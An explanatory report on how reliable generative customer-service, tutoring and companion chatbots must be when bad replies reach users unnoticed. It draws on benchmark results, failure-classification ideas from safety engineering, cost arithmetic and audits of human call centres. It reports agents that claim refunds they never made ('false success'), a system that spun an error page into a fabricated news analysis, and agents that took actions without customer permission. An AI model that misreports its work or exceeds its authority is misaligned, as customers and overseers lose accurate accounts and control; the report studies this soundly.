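# Generative chatbots in customer service, tutoring, games and companionship: how reliable they must be when failures go unnoticed

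## What is an undetected failure, and why does it matter when a chatbot works alone?

A generative chatbot uses a large language model to write each reply instead of choosing from prepared answers. Companies offer these chatbots to customers who want a refund, pupils stuck on their homework, players talking to a character in a game, and people who want company. In many of these products, nobody reads the reply before the user does. The company or institution that offers the chatbot is its deployer, and the developer, often a different firm, trained the underlying model.

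An undetected failure is a bad reply that reaches the user without the model, a checking system or a member of staff flagging it. The model writes bad replies as fluently as good ones. A bad reply can be false, report an action that never took place, or be true but harmful.

### One request, from message to reply

Suppose an airline customer tells the chatbot that her Friday flight no longer suits her and asks it to cancel the flight and refund the fare. The airline has connected the chatbot to its booking system, so the model can look up and change bookings. People in the field call a model that can do this an agent.

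The model has to work out which flight she means. If she has two bookings on Friday and the model guesses between them instead of asking her, nothing shows that there was a problem. The next step is the identity check. The airline can enforce this with ordinary code that keeps the booking locked until she types a valid reference, so a mistake here tends to stop the conversation visibly.

Then the model needs the refund rules. In a well-built product, a search step fetches the relevant page of the airline's policy, and the model bases its reply on that page. This is called grounding, and it lets someone check the reply against the page afterwards. The check can expose a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as a refund condition that the page does not contain. It will not expose an error caused by fetching last year's page, because the reply will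 match its source.

Errors are easy to miss when a chatbot queries a booking system. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) found that online services of the kind agents call often return a success code and a readable response both when a query matches nothing and when the server can't interpret it. If the model asks for bookings with the status "active" but the system only knows the word "confirmed", the list comes back empty, and the chatbot may tell the customer that she has no booking. Li and Guo tested twelve models on failures of this sort. The models noticed the problem in 12% of cases, wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find in 41%, made up a figure in another 12%, and never repaired the query. This particular problem had a simple fix. When the researchers added the permitted words to the service's machine-readable description, the misses fell from 88 out of 88 attempts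 to 0 out of 89.

If the query works, the model calculates the refund and sends the cancellation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in simulated airline support. A limit in code would stop a refund larger than the fare but let through a smaller one that is still wrong.

Last, the model writes its reply, which may not match what happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an agent that reports a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani calls this false success and counted it in 9,876 simulated support conversations, in which a program checked the final state of the database. Agents failed the task in 1,730 of them. False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks,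 or roughly one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. The models date from around the end of 2025, and the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for set phrases, a crude method, though it agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Some products pass the finished reply through a filter or a second model before sending it. After that, only the customer can catch a mistake. If the reply wrongly tells her that her money will arrive within five working days, she has no reason to doubt it until those days have passed. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful*, a chapter of a design guide, uses the term "background errors" for cases that neither the user nor the system notices. It warns that user feedback is unlikely to reveal these errors, so the deployer has to look for them.

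### The four outcomes

Every reply is either good or bad, and either flagged or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows invented counts for each outcome across 1,000 requests, 900 of which the model gets right.

| | Flagged before delivery | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reply** | 45 (false alarm: the customer waits for no reason) | 855 (the product works) |
| **Bad reply** | 70 (caught in time) | 30 (undetected failure) |

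A detector is anything used to flag bad replies, whether it is the model's own confidence, a second model, a rule in code or a filter. The detector in the table flags 70 of the 100 bad replies, a detection rate of 70%, and 45 of the 900 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the chatbot holds back every flagged reply, it answers the other 885 requests itself, so its coverage is 88.5%. Of the 885 answers customers receive, 30 are bad, or about 3.4%, and these look the same to customers as the 855 good ones.

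A flag is useful only if the product then responds sensibly. Graceful failure means failing in a way that limits the harm. The chatbot can ask a question, abstain (decline to answer because it may be wrong), or make a handoff, which transfers the conversation to a human. Advani's count includes many failures in which the agent reported that it could not do the task or passed the customer on. These made up 44% of all failures and 79% of those in the telecom tasks, where false success fell to 3%. This may be because the simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check whether a change had taken effect, but Advani had only one such set of tasks and treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

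### Automation and augmentation

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on who sees the reply first. In augmentation, a person reviews the model's output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with suggested code. In automation, the output goes straight to the user. Rabanser and colleagues classify customer-service chatbots as automation, and argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

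Suppose the model writes 100 replies to customers and ten are wrong. If it drafts for a support clerk, the clerk reads all 100, corrects ten and probably still finishes sooner than if they had written them all. If it works unattended, ten customers get a wrong answer, and whether ten is too many depends on how much harm each one does. Rabanser and colleagues qualify their 90% figure with the condition that the agent fails unpredictably on the rest. Much of the argument depends on this condition, because if all ten errors concerned group bookings, the airline could send those to staff and let the chatbot handle everything else alone.

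Human review is a weak safeguard when approval is a formality. A clerk who approves each draft in two seconds, for example, is in effect running an automated system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that in such cases the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy gives it. The paper proposes measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also proposes inserting deliberately wrong proposals, which are blocked from taking effect, to see which reviewers notice.

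Much customer support falls between the two arrangements. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes a setup in which a chatbot takes every request first and a human steps in only when the automated reply is insufficient. The handoff depends on detecting that the reply is insufficient, so an undetected failure never reaches the human.

### From "I didn't understand" to fluent prose

Older chatbots followed a script: staff wrote the answers in advance, and the software matched each message to one of them. When it found no match, the bot printed a line such as "Sorry, I didn't understand," which annoyed people but made the failure obvious. A scripted bot could also mislead someone by matching a question to the wrong answer, but staff had seen every sentence it could produce.

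When generative models arrived, replacing that fallback line looked like an obvious use for them. Clarke's personal blog post, *ChatGPT, GPT-3 & What This Means for Conversational AI*, calls this a frequently touted use of GPT-3 and leaves the decision to each company's appetite for risk. Replacing the line with a generated answer removes the visible failure on exactly the questions for which nobody had prepared an answer.

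In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) investigated 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal assistant that sends digests and alerts over messaging apps. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the model's news input should have been. The model turned the page into an industry analysis about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this behavior "fail-plausible". Nearly all of the system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most incidents. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, after anything from 13 hours to 60 days. These results come from one system, and its own operator classified the incidents. The person who caught the errors also knew how the system worked, unlike an airline's customer.

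### The same problem in safety engineering

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown systems, classifies failures by their effect and by whether anything reveals them. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a shutdown valve, which stays open during normal operation and has to close in an emergency, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, teaching slides from the Norwegian technical university NTNU.

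- If the valve closes for no reason, production stops and nobody gets hurt. That is a safe failure.
- If something prevents the valve from closing and a diagnostic alarm reports it, the failure is dangerous but detected, and staff can repair the valve.
- If the valve cannot close and no alarm goes off, the failure is dangerous and undetected. It stays hidden until the next test or the next emergency.

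Lundteigen and Rausand put a valve's failure to close in the last group because valves usually have few diagnostics. While a valve is open, nobody can tell by looking whether it is stuck.

The classes fit the four outcomes quite well. A false alarm that sends a good reply to a human is a safe failure, because the only loss is service. A bad reply that a detector stops is dangerous and detected. A bad reply that gets past the detector is dangerous and undetected, like the valve that will not close. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains that since the standard's 2010 edition, a failure counts as safe only if it moves the system to its safe state or makes that more likely. A wrong answer that the customer happens to ignore is therefore not a safe failure.

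One of the standard's measures, the safe failure fraction, can improve even when just as many bad replies reach users. It is the share of failures that are either safe or detected. With the invented numbers in the table, that is 45 plus 70 out of 145, or 79%. A deployer could raise it to 90% by making the detector so sensitive that it stops 200 good replies instead of 45, but the same 30 bad replies would still go out.

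The analogy has limits. A chemical plant is in a safe state when it is shut down. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is handing the conversation to a person, which is safe only if someone answers. A companion app that stops replying to a distressed user at night has not reached a safe state. A stuck valve also stays stuck until a test finds it, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so passing a test proves less about a chatbot.

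### History: which uses could people trust, 2020 to 2023

The question is about as old as the commercial use of these models. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in June 2020 and sold access to it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. In *GPT-3*, an industry column published that December, Dale (2020) asked what the model was good for and whether anyone could trust it. Dale's main worry was that nothing tied its output to the truth. It often answered questions correctly and often did not, and a reader who did not already know the answer could not tell the difference. Dale concluded that someone who cannot trust some of the answers cannot trust any of them. Dale thought the model was fine for fiction, poetry and fantasy game dialogue. It was also mostly fine for writing tools whose users could accept, edit or reject each text, although Dale warned that people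 learn to over-rely on them. Dale considered question answering and advice "a risk too far".

Dale's conclusion holds as long as nothing can separate the good answers from the bad. A detector that does so even moderately well weakens that conclusion, but Dale had no measurements of how well detectors worked on GPT-3's answers.

OpenAI drew similar lines in its rules. In September 2020 it required a review of every application before launch, and asked how open-ended and risky the product was and who would use it. The safeguards it listed included a human in the loop, content filters and limits on topics. A support bot could pass this review. When Christiaan asked about one in *Are we allowed to create public-facing (custom trained) support chat bots*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the reply called it a good use case and pointed to the review. *Exploring GPT-3*, a 2021 Packt handbook,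 considered a bot that answered only from a supplied file of answers "almost-always approvable" under the guidelines.

Companion chatbots had to meet a much higher standard. The guidelines, as a developer quotes them in the forum thread *Safety guidance*, banned flirtatious and romantic bots and allowed social chatbots only occasionally, with "extremely strong controls" on topics. An OpenAI employee in the thread went further and said open-ended chatbots were not allowed. A reply in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, lists OpenAI's reasons, including false information in a medical emergency and outputs that encourage self-harm. One developer objected that a game character could hardly do harm by stating something false, a point Dale would have agreed with, and that the rules should therefore consider context.

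OpenAI enforced the rules in 2021, when it told Jason Rohrer that Project December, his service for building companion bots, broke its guidelines. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, Rohrer had to filter sensitive topics, monitor what users did and stop them from customizing bots. OpenAI later loosened its requirements. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025), developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from November 9, 2022, three weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The October 2025 version contained a narrower rule that prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as medicine, education and credit, without human review.

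By February 2023, the debate had moved from which applications to allow to how much accuracy each one needs. In a blog post that month, *How accurate do chatGPT texts need to be?*, Reiter argued that this depends on the text's purpose, the workflow and the kind of error. Errors are probably acceptable when the model only makes suggestions to a writer. When a person corrects the model's text, errors are acceptable if that person can find and fix them in reasonable time. Doctors who check automatic summaries of consultations, for example, must remove every critical error but can leave a few trivial ones. Far fewer errors are tolerable when the text goes straight to the reader. Tolerance also depends on the subject, since readers seem to accept the 1.5 factual errors that human sportswriters averaged in a 300-word basketball story.

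Reiter also separated errors that readers can spot from errors they cannot. ChatGPT wrote a weather forecast in which the wind blew from "NWAL", which anyone can see is wrong. When asked how many general-purpose registers (small storage slots inside a processor) the ARM design has, it answered 32 instead of 31. Reiter, who teaches the subject, caught the mistake but doubted that a student would.

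## How reliable does a chatbot have to be if nobody checks it?

According to Reiter, the required reliability depends on the use. For a chatbot that works alone, simple arithmetic with three rates makes this more precise: the accuracy *a* (the share of replies that are good), the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. To keep things simple, each conversation counts as one reply, and every flagged conversation goes to a member of staff.

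### From accuracy to undetected failures

A share 1 − a of the replies is bad, and the detector misses a share 1 − d of those. Staff receive the bad replies that the detector catches, plus the good ones that it flags by mistake. As shares of all conversations:

- undetected failures = (1 − a)(1 − d)
- handoffs = (1 − a)d + af

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations with an accuracy of 95%, and its detector has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The chatbot writes 5,000 bad replies. The detector catches 3,000 of them, and the other 2,000 reach customers. The detector also flags 9,500 of the 95,000 good replies, so staff receive 12,500 conversations and the chatbot finishes the other 87,500 alone.

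With no detector, the model's accuracy would have to reach 98% to deliver as few bad replies. So a fairly mediocre detector can stand in for three percentage points of accuracy, at the price of a lot of needless handoffs. (A later section gives detection rates that researchers have measured.)

As the model improves, a larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms, because there are fewer bad replies to catch. If the model were 99% accurate, the same detector would catch 600 bad replies and flag 9,900 good ones.

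### Putting a price on failure

Suppose the company saves $5 on every conversation the chatbot finishes alone and loses $200 on every undetected failure. Without the detector, it saves $500,000 and loses $1,000,000, for a net loss of $500,000. With the detector, it saves $437,500 and loses $400,000, for a net gain of $37,500.

The chatbot saves money only if the share of bad replies among those that reach users is below the saving per reply divided by the loss per bad reply, which here is 5/200, or 2.5%. The detector lowers that share from 5% to 2.3% (2,000 of 87,500 replies), just under the limit. If it caught 55% of bad replies instead of 60%, the company would lose $11,250.

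The table shows the lowest accuracy at which the company breaks even for different losses per failure, with the same $5 saving and the same detector as before.

| Loss per undetected failure | Accuracy needed without a detector | Accuracy needed with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 75% | 57% |
| $200 | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| $2,000 | 99.75% | 99.44% |
| $50,000 | 99.99% | 99.98% |

The cost of a failure matters far more here than the detector does. When errors are rare, the detector multiplies the error rate the company can tolerate by about (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 2.25 here. A tenfold change in the cost of a failure changes the tolerable error rate roughly tenfold. If a failure costs $200 and the model is more than about 99.6% accurate, the company would do better without this detector, because it holds back too many good replies for each bad one.

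Economists' tools can handle the same trade-off one reply at a time. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) calculate the total cost of each query by adding the cost of running the model, a price for delay, and a price for answering wrongly or declining to answer. To minimize that total, a chatbot should decline whenever the probability of an error times its price exceeds the price of declining. In the illustrative company, declining forfeits the $5 saving, so the chatbot should pass a query to staff whenever its reply has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. This only works if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right.

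Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error costs perhaps $1 in a shop's search engine and more than $100 in a hospital's medical notes. The cost of running the model hardly matters by comparison. They found that on hard mathematics problems, models that reason at length before answering were worth the extra expense if a mistake cost more than one cent and the delay didn't matter.

The break-even rule has some large gaps:

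- It uses an average loss. If 999 failures in 1,000 cost nothing and the last costs $200,000, the average is still $200, but a small company might not survive the bad one. And for a reply that could get someone killed, most people would want a limit on how often it happens, whatever the savings.
- It treats a handoff as costing no more than a conversation that staff would have handled anyway. In practice the customer may have to wait and explain everything again.
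- Someone has to know the loss. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which develops a similar framework, imagines applying it to a support center where a human expert deals with the model's failures. It leaves the losses from failures that the expert doesn't identify as a possible extension. For undetected failures, those losses are most of what a deployer needs to know.
- It assumes that staff never make mistakes. Dropping this assumption changes the result a great deal, as the figures for human phone staff below make clear.

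### Daily use adds up

A traveler might contact an airline three times a year, while some people talk to a companion app every day. If each conversation has a probability p of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one such failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one conversation doesn't change the chance of failure in another.

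| Failure rate per conversation | 3 conversations a year | 150 (a pupil on school days) | 365 (a daily user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 78% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

A chatbot that fails in only 0.1% of conversations still gives someone who uses it once a day about a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 36,000 conversations. Whether a chatbot needs to be that reliable depends on the kind of failure. A 31% chance of getting a film's release date wrong once a year would be acceptable, but the same chance of a reply that encourages self-harm would be intolerable.

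Failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose an app has a million users who each have one conversation a day, and 0.1% of conversations fail, which makes 365,000 failures a year. If these fall at random, about 306,000 people get at least one. Suppose instead that all the failures happen to the 1% of users who keep returning to a particular subject, and that a tenth of their conversations go wrong. Only 10,000 people then get a failure, but they get about 36 each. The overall failure rate is the same, but the product is very unreliable for one group, who may well be the people with the most at stake.

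Failures can also cluster in time. If a faulty update or an outdated policy page ruined every conversation on one day in a thousand, each user's yearly risk would still be 31%. But in most years nothing would happen, and in the others a million people would get a bad reply on the same day. The deployer would face something closer to a product recall than to a steady flow of complaints.

One advantage of bunched failures is that a deployer can identify the kind of conversation where they occur and send those conversations to staff, as with the airline's group bookings.

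### Are people nearly perfect?

Whether 99.9% reliability is a demanding standard depends partly on how well people do the same job. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) argued that AI researchers measure average performance, while many jobs depend on worst-case performance, where people do extremely well. In the US, there is about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion.

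Vance made a similar estimate for offensive speech. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and Vance assumed that about once a year an employee makes the news for shouting racial slurs at a customer. If one such incident in ten makes the news, a language model would have to shout slurs at fewer than one in 2.5 billion customers to match the staff. Vance had worked on AI for the McDonald's drive-through, where the language model could not generate any text and every spoken line needed approval in advance.

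Vance presents these as rough estimates, and the McDonald's figure is especially shaky. If only one incident in 10,000 makes the news, the rate becomes one in 2.5 million. Commenters on Vance's post raised more basic objections. ArthurB replied that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most mistakes with the next decision. Ivan Vendrov thought it unfair to compare a model's accuracy at classification with people's success at avoiding catastrophe, since a driver who doesn't understand something ahead will slow down just in case. In this report's terms, much of the reliability Vance measured is graceful failure. Bucky observed that if people weren't reliable at a task, it would not exist or would be less demanding.

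Vance also counts only disasters, so an employee who forgets the fries does not affect the 2.5 billion figure. The comparison seems fair for slurs or for advice that could kill someone, and the standard for those is that high. But the comparison has little bearing on how often a chatbot may misquote a refund rule.

Seven years earlier, Dan Luu's *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans* (2015) had argued nearly the opposite about everyday errors. Luu thinks critics compare AI with an ideal employee, whereas apathetic people in badly designed systems do much of the first-line service work. Luu lists the 32 steps it took to book an MRI scan for a painful jaw. The clinic's staff first tried to schedule a scan of the pituitary gland, and the clinic had sent Luu's dentist a referral form that no outsider could legally fill in. A 2023 update describes a tire shop employee who told Luu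 to drop in for work that, according to the manager, needed an appointment. Luu thought a language model would probably do better than the man at the shop's desk, but worse than a decent web form.

Luu makes two claims in the essay, and they need different evidence. The first is that human service is often poor. The second is that companies will replace people even with something significantly worse if it is much cheaper, as they did with phone trees (the recorded menus that tell callers to press 1 for billing). This is a prediction about companies, and it could come true without customers being any better served. In one of Luu's examples, Google automated so much of its support that a customer ran a Facebook ad to find a Google employee who would help. Luu supports the first claim mostly with personal anecdotes, but government auditors have measured the quality of human service.

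### How often do phone staff get the answer right?

For *Medicare* (2004), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, made 420 test calls to the help line of Medicare, the public health insurance program for elderly and disabled people. The auditors asked six common questions 70 times each. Staff could read prepared answers from their screens. They answered accurately in 61% of the calls and inaccurately in 29%. The other 10% produced no answer, mostly because staff transferred the call to a closed office or the line dropped. When asked about power wheelchairs, one employee confused "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, with the trunk of a car, and said Medicare would pay only if the wheelchair fit in the trunk.

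The errors were far from independent, since about 45% of the inaccurate answers were to a single question, about a $600 credit for people on low incomes. Staff got it wrong in 55 of 70 calls, generally because the correct answer needed a second script that they did not look up. The 61% figure also reflects strict marking, since GAO counted incomplete answers as inaccurate, over the objection of the agency that runs Medicare. The help line had more than doubled its staff that year to cope with a new law.

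Other audits found lower rates. GAO's *Call Centers Need to Improve Responses to Policy-Oriented Questions from Providers* (2004) covers 300 test calls with harder questions about Medicare billing policy, and only 4% of the responses were correct and complete. Two years later, GAO made 864 calls to the call centers of companies selling Medicare drug plans and got accurate and complete answers in about a third of them, with rates ranging from 20% to 60% across centers. Staff could not answer 15% of the questions, but those callers at least knew they had no answer yet.

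Canadian taxpayers fare no better when they phone their tax agency. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports on 167 calls in which auditors asked the agency general questions between February and May 2025. Agents accurately answered 56% of benefits questions and 54% of business tax questions, but only 17% of questions about individual taxes. Callers waited about half an hour.

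The official figures for American tax lines are much higher. According to the Internal Revenue Service's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, staff at the US tax authority correctly answered 86.3% of tax law questions and 85.2% of account questions by phone in the 2025 fiscal year. Both rates had been about 93% in 2021. An outside check suggests similar or slightly better accuracy. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax listened to 200 recorded calls from early 2025 and found inaccurate information in 14 (7%). The number of calls that fell short rose to 52 when long holds, dropped calls and rudeness were also counted. In nine, the employee promised to transfer the caller but the transfer never happened, a failure that also matters for chatbots whose safety depends on a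 handoff.

Measured human accuracy therefore ranges from 4% to 93%, partly because some questions were harder and partly because the marking differed. In one month, a Medicare subcontractor that monitored staff reported an accuracy of about 94% over all questions, while a stricter study of questions about the new drug benefit found between 39% and 69%. According to GAO, the routine monitoring could pass a call in which the employee gave some correct information but not enough to answer the question. A company could make either its staff or its chatbot look more accurate by marking one more leniently than the other. All these figures come from government programs with complicated rules, so they may not apply to an online shop, and they don't cover tutoring or companionship.

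In auditors' one direct comparison, Canadian auditors put just six tax questions to Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie, which did not yet use generative AI, got two right, while the public tools got five. Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee that the agency had loaded Charlie only with information on personal income tax, so it did poorly on business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). The agency switched Charlie to generative AI in November 2025. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the new version scored about 90% in tests before release, but the agency acknowledged that it could not confirm the accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. That 90% is not directly comparable with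 the 17% for human agents, because the questions and the markers were different.

Human error changes the break-even rule. If staff answer wrongly in a share h of conversations and each error also costs L, a chatbot that saves s per conversation is worth having as long as its share of bad replies stays below h + s/L. If h is 13.7%, the IRS error rate for tax law, the illustrative company could accept bad replies in up to 16.2% of the conversations its chatbot finishes, instead of 2.5%.

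It also lowers the estimated benefit of the detector. Staff would now give wrong answers in about 1,700 of the 12,500 conversations it sends them, including about 1,300 in which the chatbot had a good reply ready. Customers would receive about 3,700 wrong answers in total, compared with 5,000 without the detector, so it would prevent about 1,300 errors rather than 3,000. If the staff were as inaccurate as Canada's agents on individual taxes, they would give more than 10,000 wrong answers in these conversations, and the company would do better to switch the detector off.

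A chatbot with the same error rate as a person may make very different errors, so the two are not equivalent. But for routine factual questions, many human services fall far short of the near-perfect accuracy that some say an unsupervised chatbot needs.

### Who pays for the mistake?

The $200 in the example is the company's loss, and the customer's can be quite different. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error by what it is worth to the organization that deploys the model. Their worked example is medical diagnosis. They take an average malpractice payout of $500,000, assume that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error, and estimate one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100. The price of an error comes out at $333, which is surely less than the loss to a patient whose doctor missed a tumor. The figure is so low because, on these assumptions, only about one error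 in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit.

Sometimes an institution faces no penalty for giving bad advice, a poor incentive that predates chatbots. Canadians who file their taxes incorrectly after bad advice from the tax agency's call center have no legal recourse, according to a tax lawyer quoted by CJME, a Canadian radio station. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the accuracy of what agents told callers made up less than 9% of their performance score.

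Users are particularly likely to bear the cost of an undetected failure, because they cannot claim for an error they never notice. Suppose each failure costs a customer of the illustrative company $200, but only one in ten affected customers notices and gets the money back. The company then loses an average of $20 per failure. It gains $397,500 with the detector and $400,000 without it, so it would make slightly more money by switching the detector off. That would send customers another 3,000 bad replies and raise their unrecovered losses from $360,000 to $900,000. Court rulings that hold companies to what their chatbots tell customers move some of this cost back to the company, but only for failures that somebody discovers.

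## How reliable are current systems in tests?

Researchers usually measure how reliable a customer-service chatbot is by having it serve simulated customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) established this approach. It was developed at Sierra, a company that builds such chatbots and has since added harder versions of the test.

### How a simulated test works

One language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The chatbot under test gets the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state that a correct agent would have left behind, so a chatbot fails the task if it convincingly reports a refund it never made.

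The instructions can include surprises. In one of Sierra's banking tests, if the chatbot freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says they have found one in a jacket pocket.

Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate attempts. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the task eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The eight attempts could be conversations with eight customers who have the same problem.

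Two chatbots with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one has a 90% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, while the other always completes 90 of them and never completes the other ten. Both score 90% on a single attempt. If a task counts only when all eight of eight attempts succeed, the first chatbot's expected score drops to 43%, while the second's stays at 90%.

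The second chatbot is easier to make safe. Running each task a few times will reveal the ten it can't do, and if those have something in common, like the group bookings in the airline example, staff can take them over. The first chatbot fails at random, so it has no such group of tasks. However, running it twice on the same request will sometimes give two different results, and the disagreement is a warning. This check can't catch a mistake that a chatbot makes every time.

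### Banking and telecom

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on 97 customer support tasks at an invented bank, which has 698 documents on products, fees and internal procedures. An average task requires about 19 of the documents and nine or ten tool calls. 51 of the tools appear only in the documents, so the chatbot has to find any it needs there.

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

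| Banking test | Best model on one attempt | One attempt | Best result on four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| March 2026, with the needed documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | no figure |

Even when given every necessary document, the best model failed about 60% of the time, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty.

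The two March results for GPT-5.2 come from different search methods. With the method that gave 13.4% for success on all four attempts, it scored 24.7% on a single attempt. It completed 13 of the 97 tasks four times in a row, but would probably have completed none if every task had carried the same 24.7% chance. Those 13 tasks account for more than half of its successes, and it succeeded only about 13% of the time on the other 84. Its failures were therefore far from random, and a bank could in principle limit the chatbot to the few kinds of request it handles dependably.

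Shi and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. About 23% involved poor searches or unwarranted assumptions. When a customer asked which account paid the highest referral bonus, for example, many agents treated this as a question about credit cards and never checked the other accounts. A real customer would have no way to notice. In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it. One agent had just looked up a dispute and found it was still under review, but paid out when the customer said the bank had approved it.

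The May result comes from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the same test. GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2, but targeted them better and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Many models carried out the right actions but then took others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, listed Qwen3.8 Max first, with a score of 51.3%. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a percentage point behind. The best score has doubled in nine months, although the tests did not all use the same search tools. If Qwen3.8 Max repeated its successes over four attempts as consistently as GPT-5.5 did, it would complete about 28% of the tasks all four times.

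Scores are very different on the older telecom test, in which the customer can also take actions, such as changing a setting on a phone. At the end of November, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. The test has 114 tasks, so a model that scores 99.1% fails about one task per full run.

The company in the earlier example needed 94.5% accuracy to break even with a detector and a loss of $200 per failure. The leading models on the telecom test would easily exceed that, but no model comes close on the banking test. Chatbot reliability therefore depends on the task, even within customer service. The telecom tasks have been public since June 2025, so developers have had time to train models for them, though they may not have done so.

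None of these scores measures how often failures go undetected. A chatbot that admits it can't complete a task usually scores zero, the same as one that invents a refund. Advani's counts showed that the mix of the two varies widely between kinds of task. A banking score of 51% means that 49% of attempts failed, but in some of those the chatbot may have told the customer it couldn't do the task.

### Have two years of new models made agents more dependable?

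A chatbot with a higher average score doesn't necessarily behave more predictably. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure dependability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files.

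They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result every time. If it succeeds in a share p of the five attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Scores remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
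- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.
- Predictability is whether an agent's confidence matches its results. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude. The ability to give successes higher confidence than failures improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
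- Safety, as they use the word, means keeping to the rules and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. A language model read the airline conversations and looked for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of a policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and severe violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of development. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

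That conclusion depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. It averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The clear improvement in rule-keeping therefore doesn't count towards it. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for progress. Consistency covers the order of the agent's actions and the computing resources it used, as well as the outcome. A customer who wants a refund doesn't care whether the agent read the policy before or after it opened the booking, but getting the same result each time makes up only one-ninth of the overall score.

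The results that measure only outcomes are harder to dismiss. Even the latest models often complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An airline's chatbot could therefore approve one passenger's refund and deny another's in identical circumstances.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would not need a separate measure of reliability, but they say current models are far from that point. The best models are now close to it on the telecom test but clearly not on the banking test.

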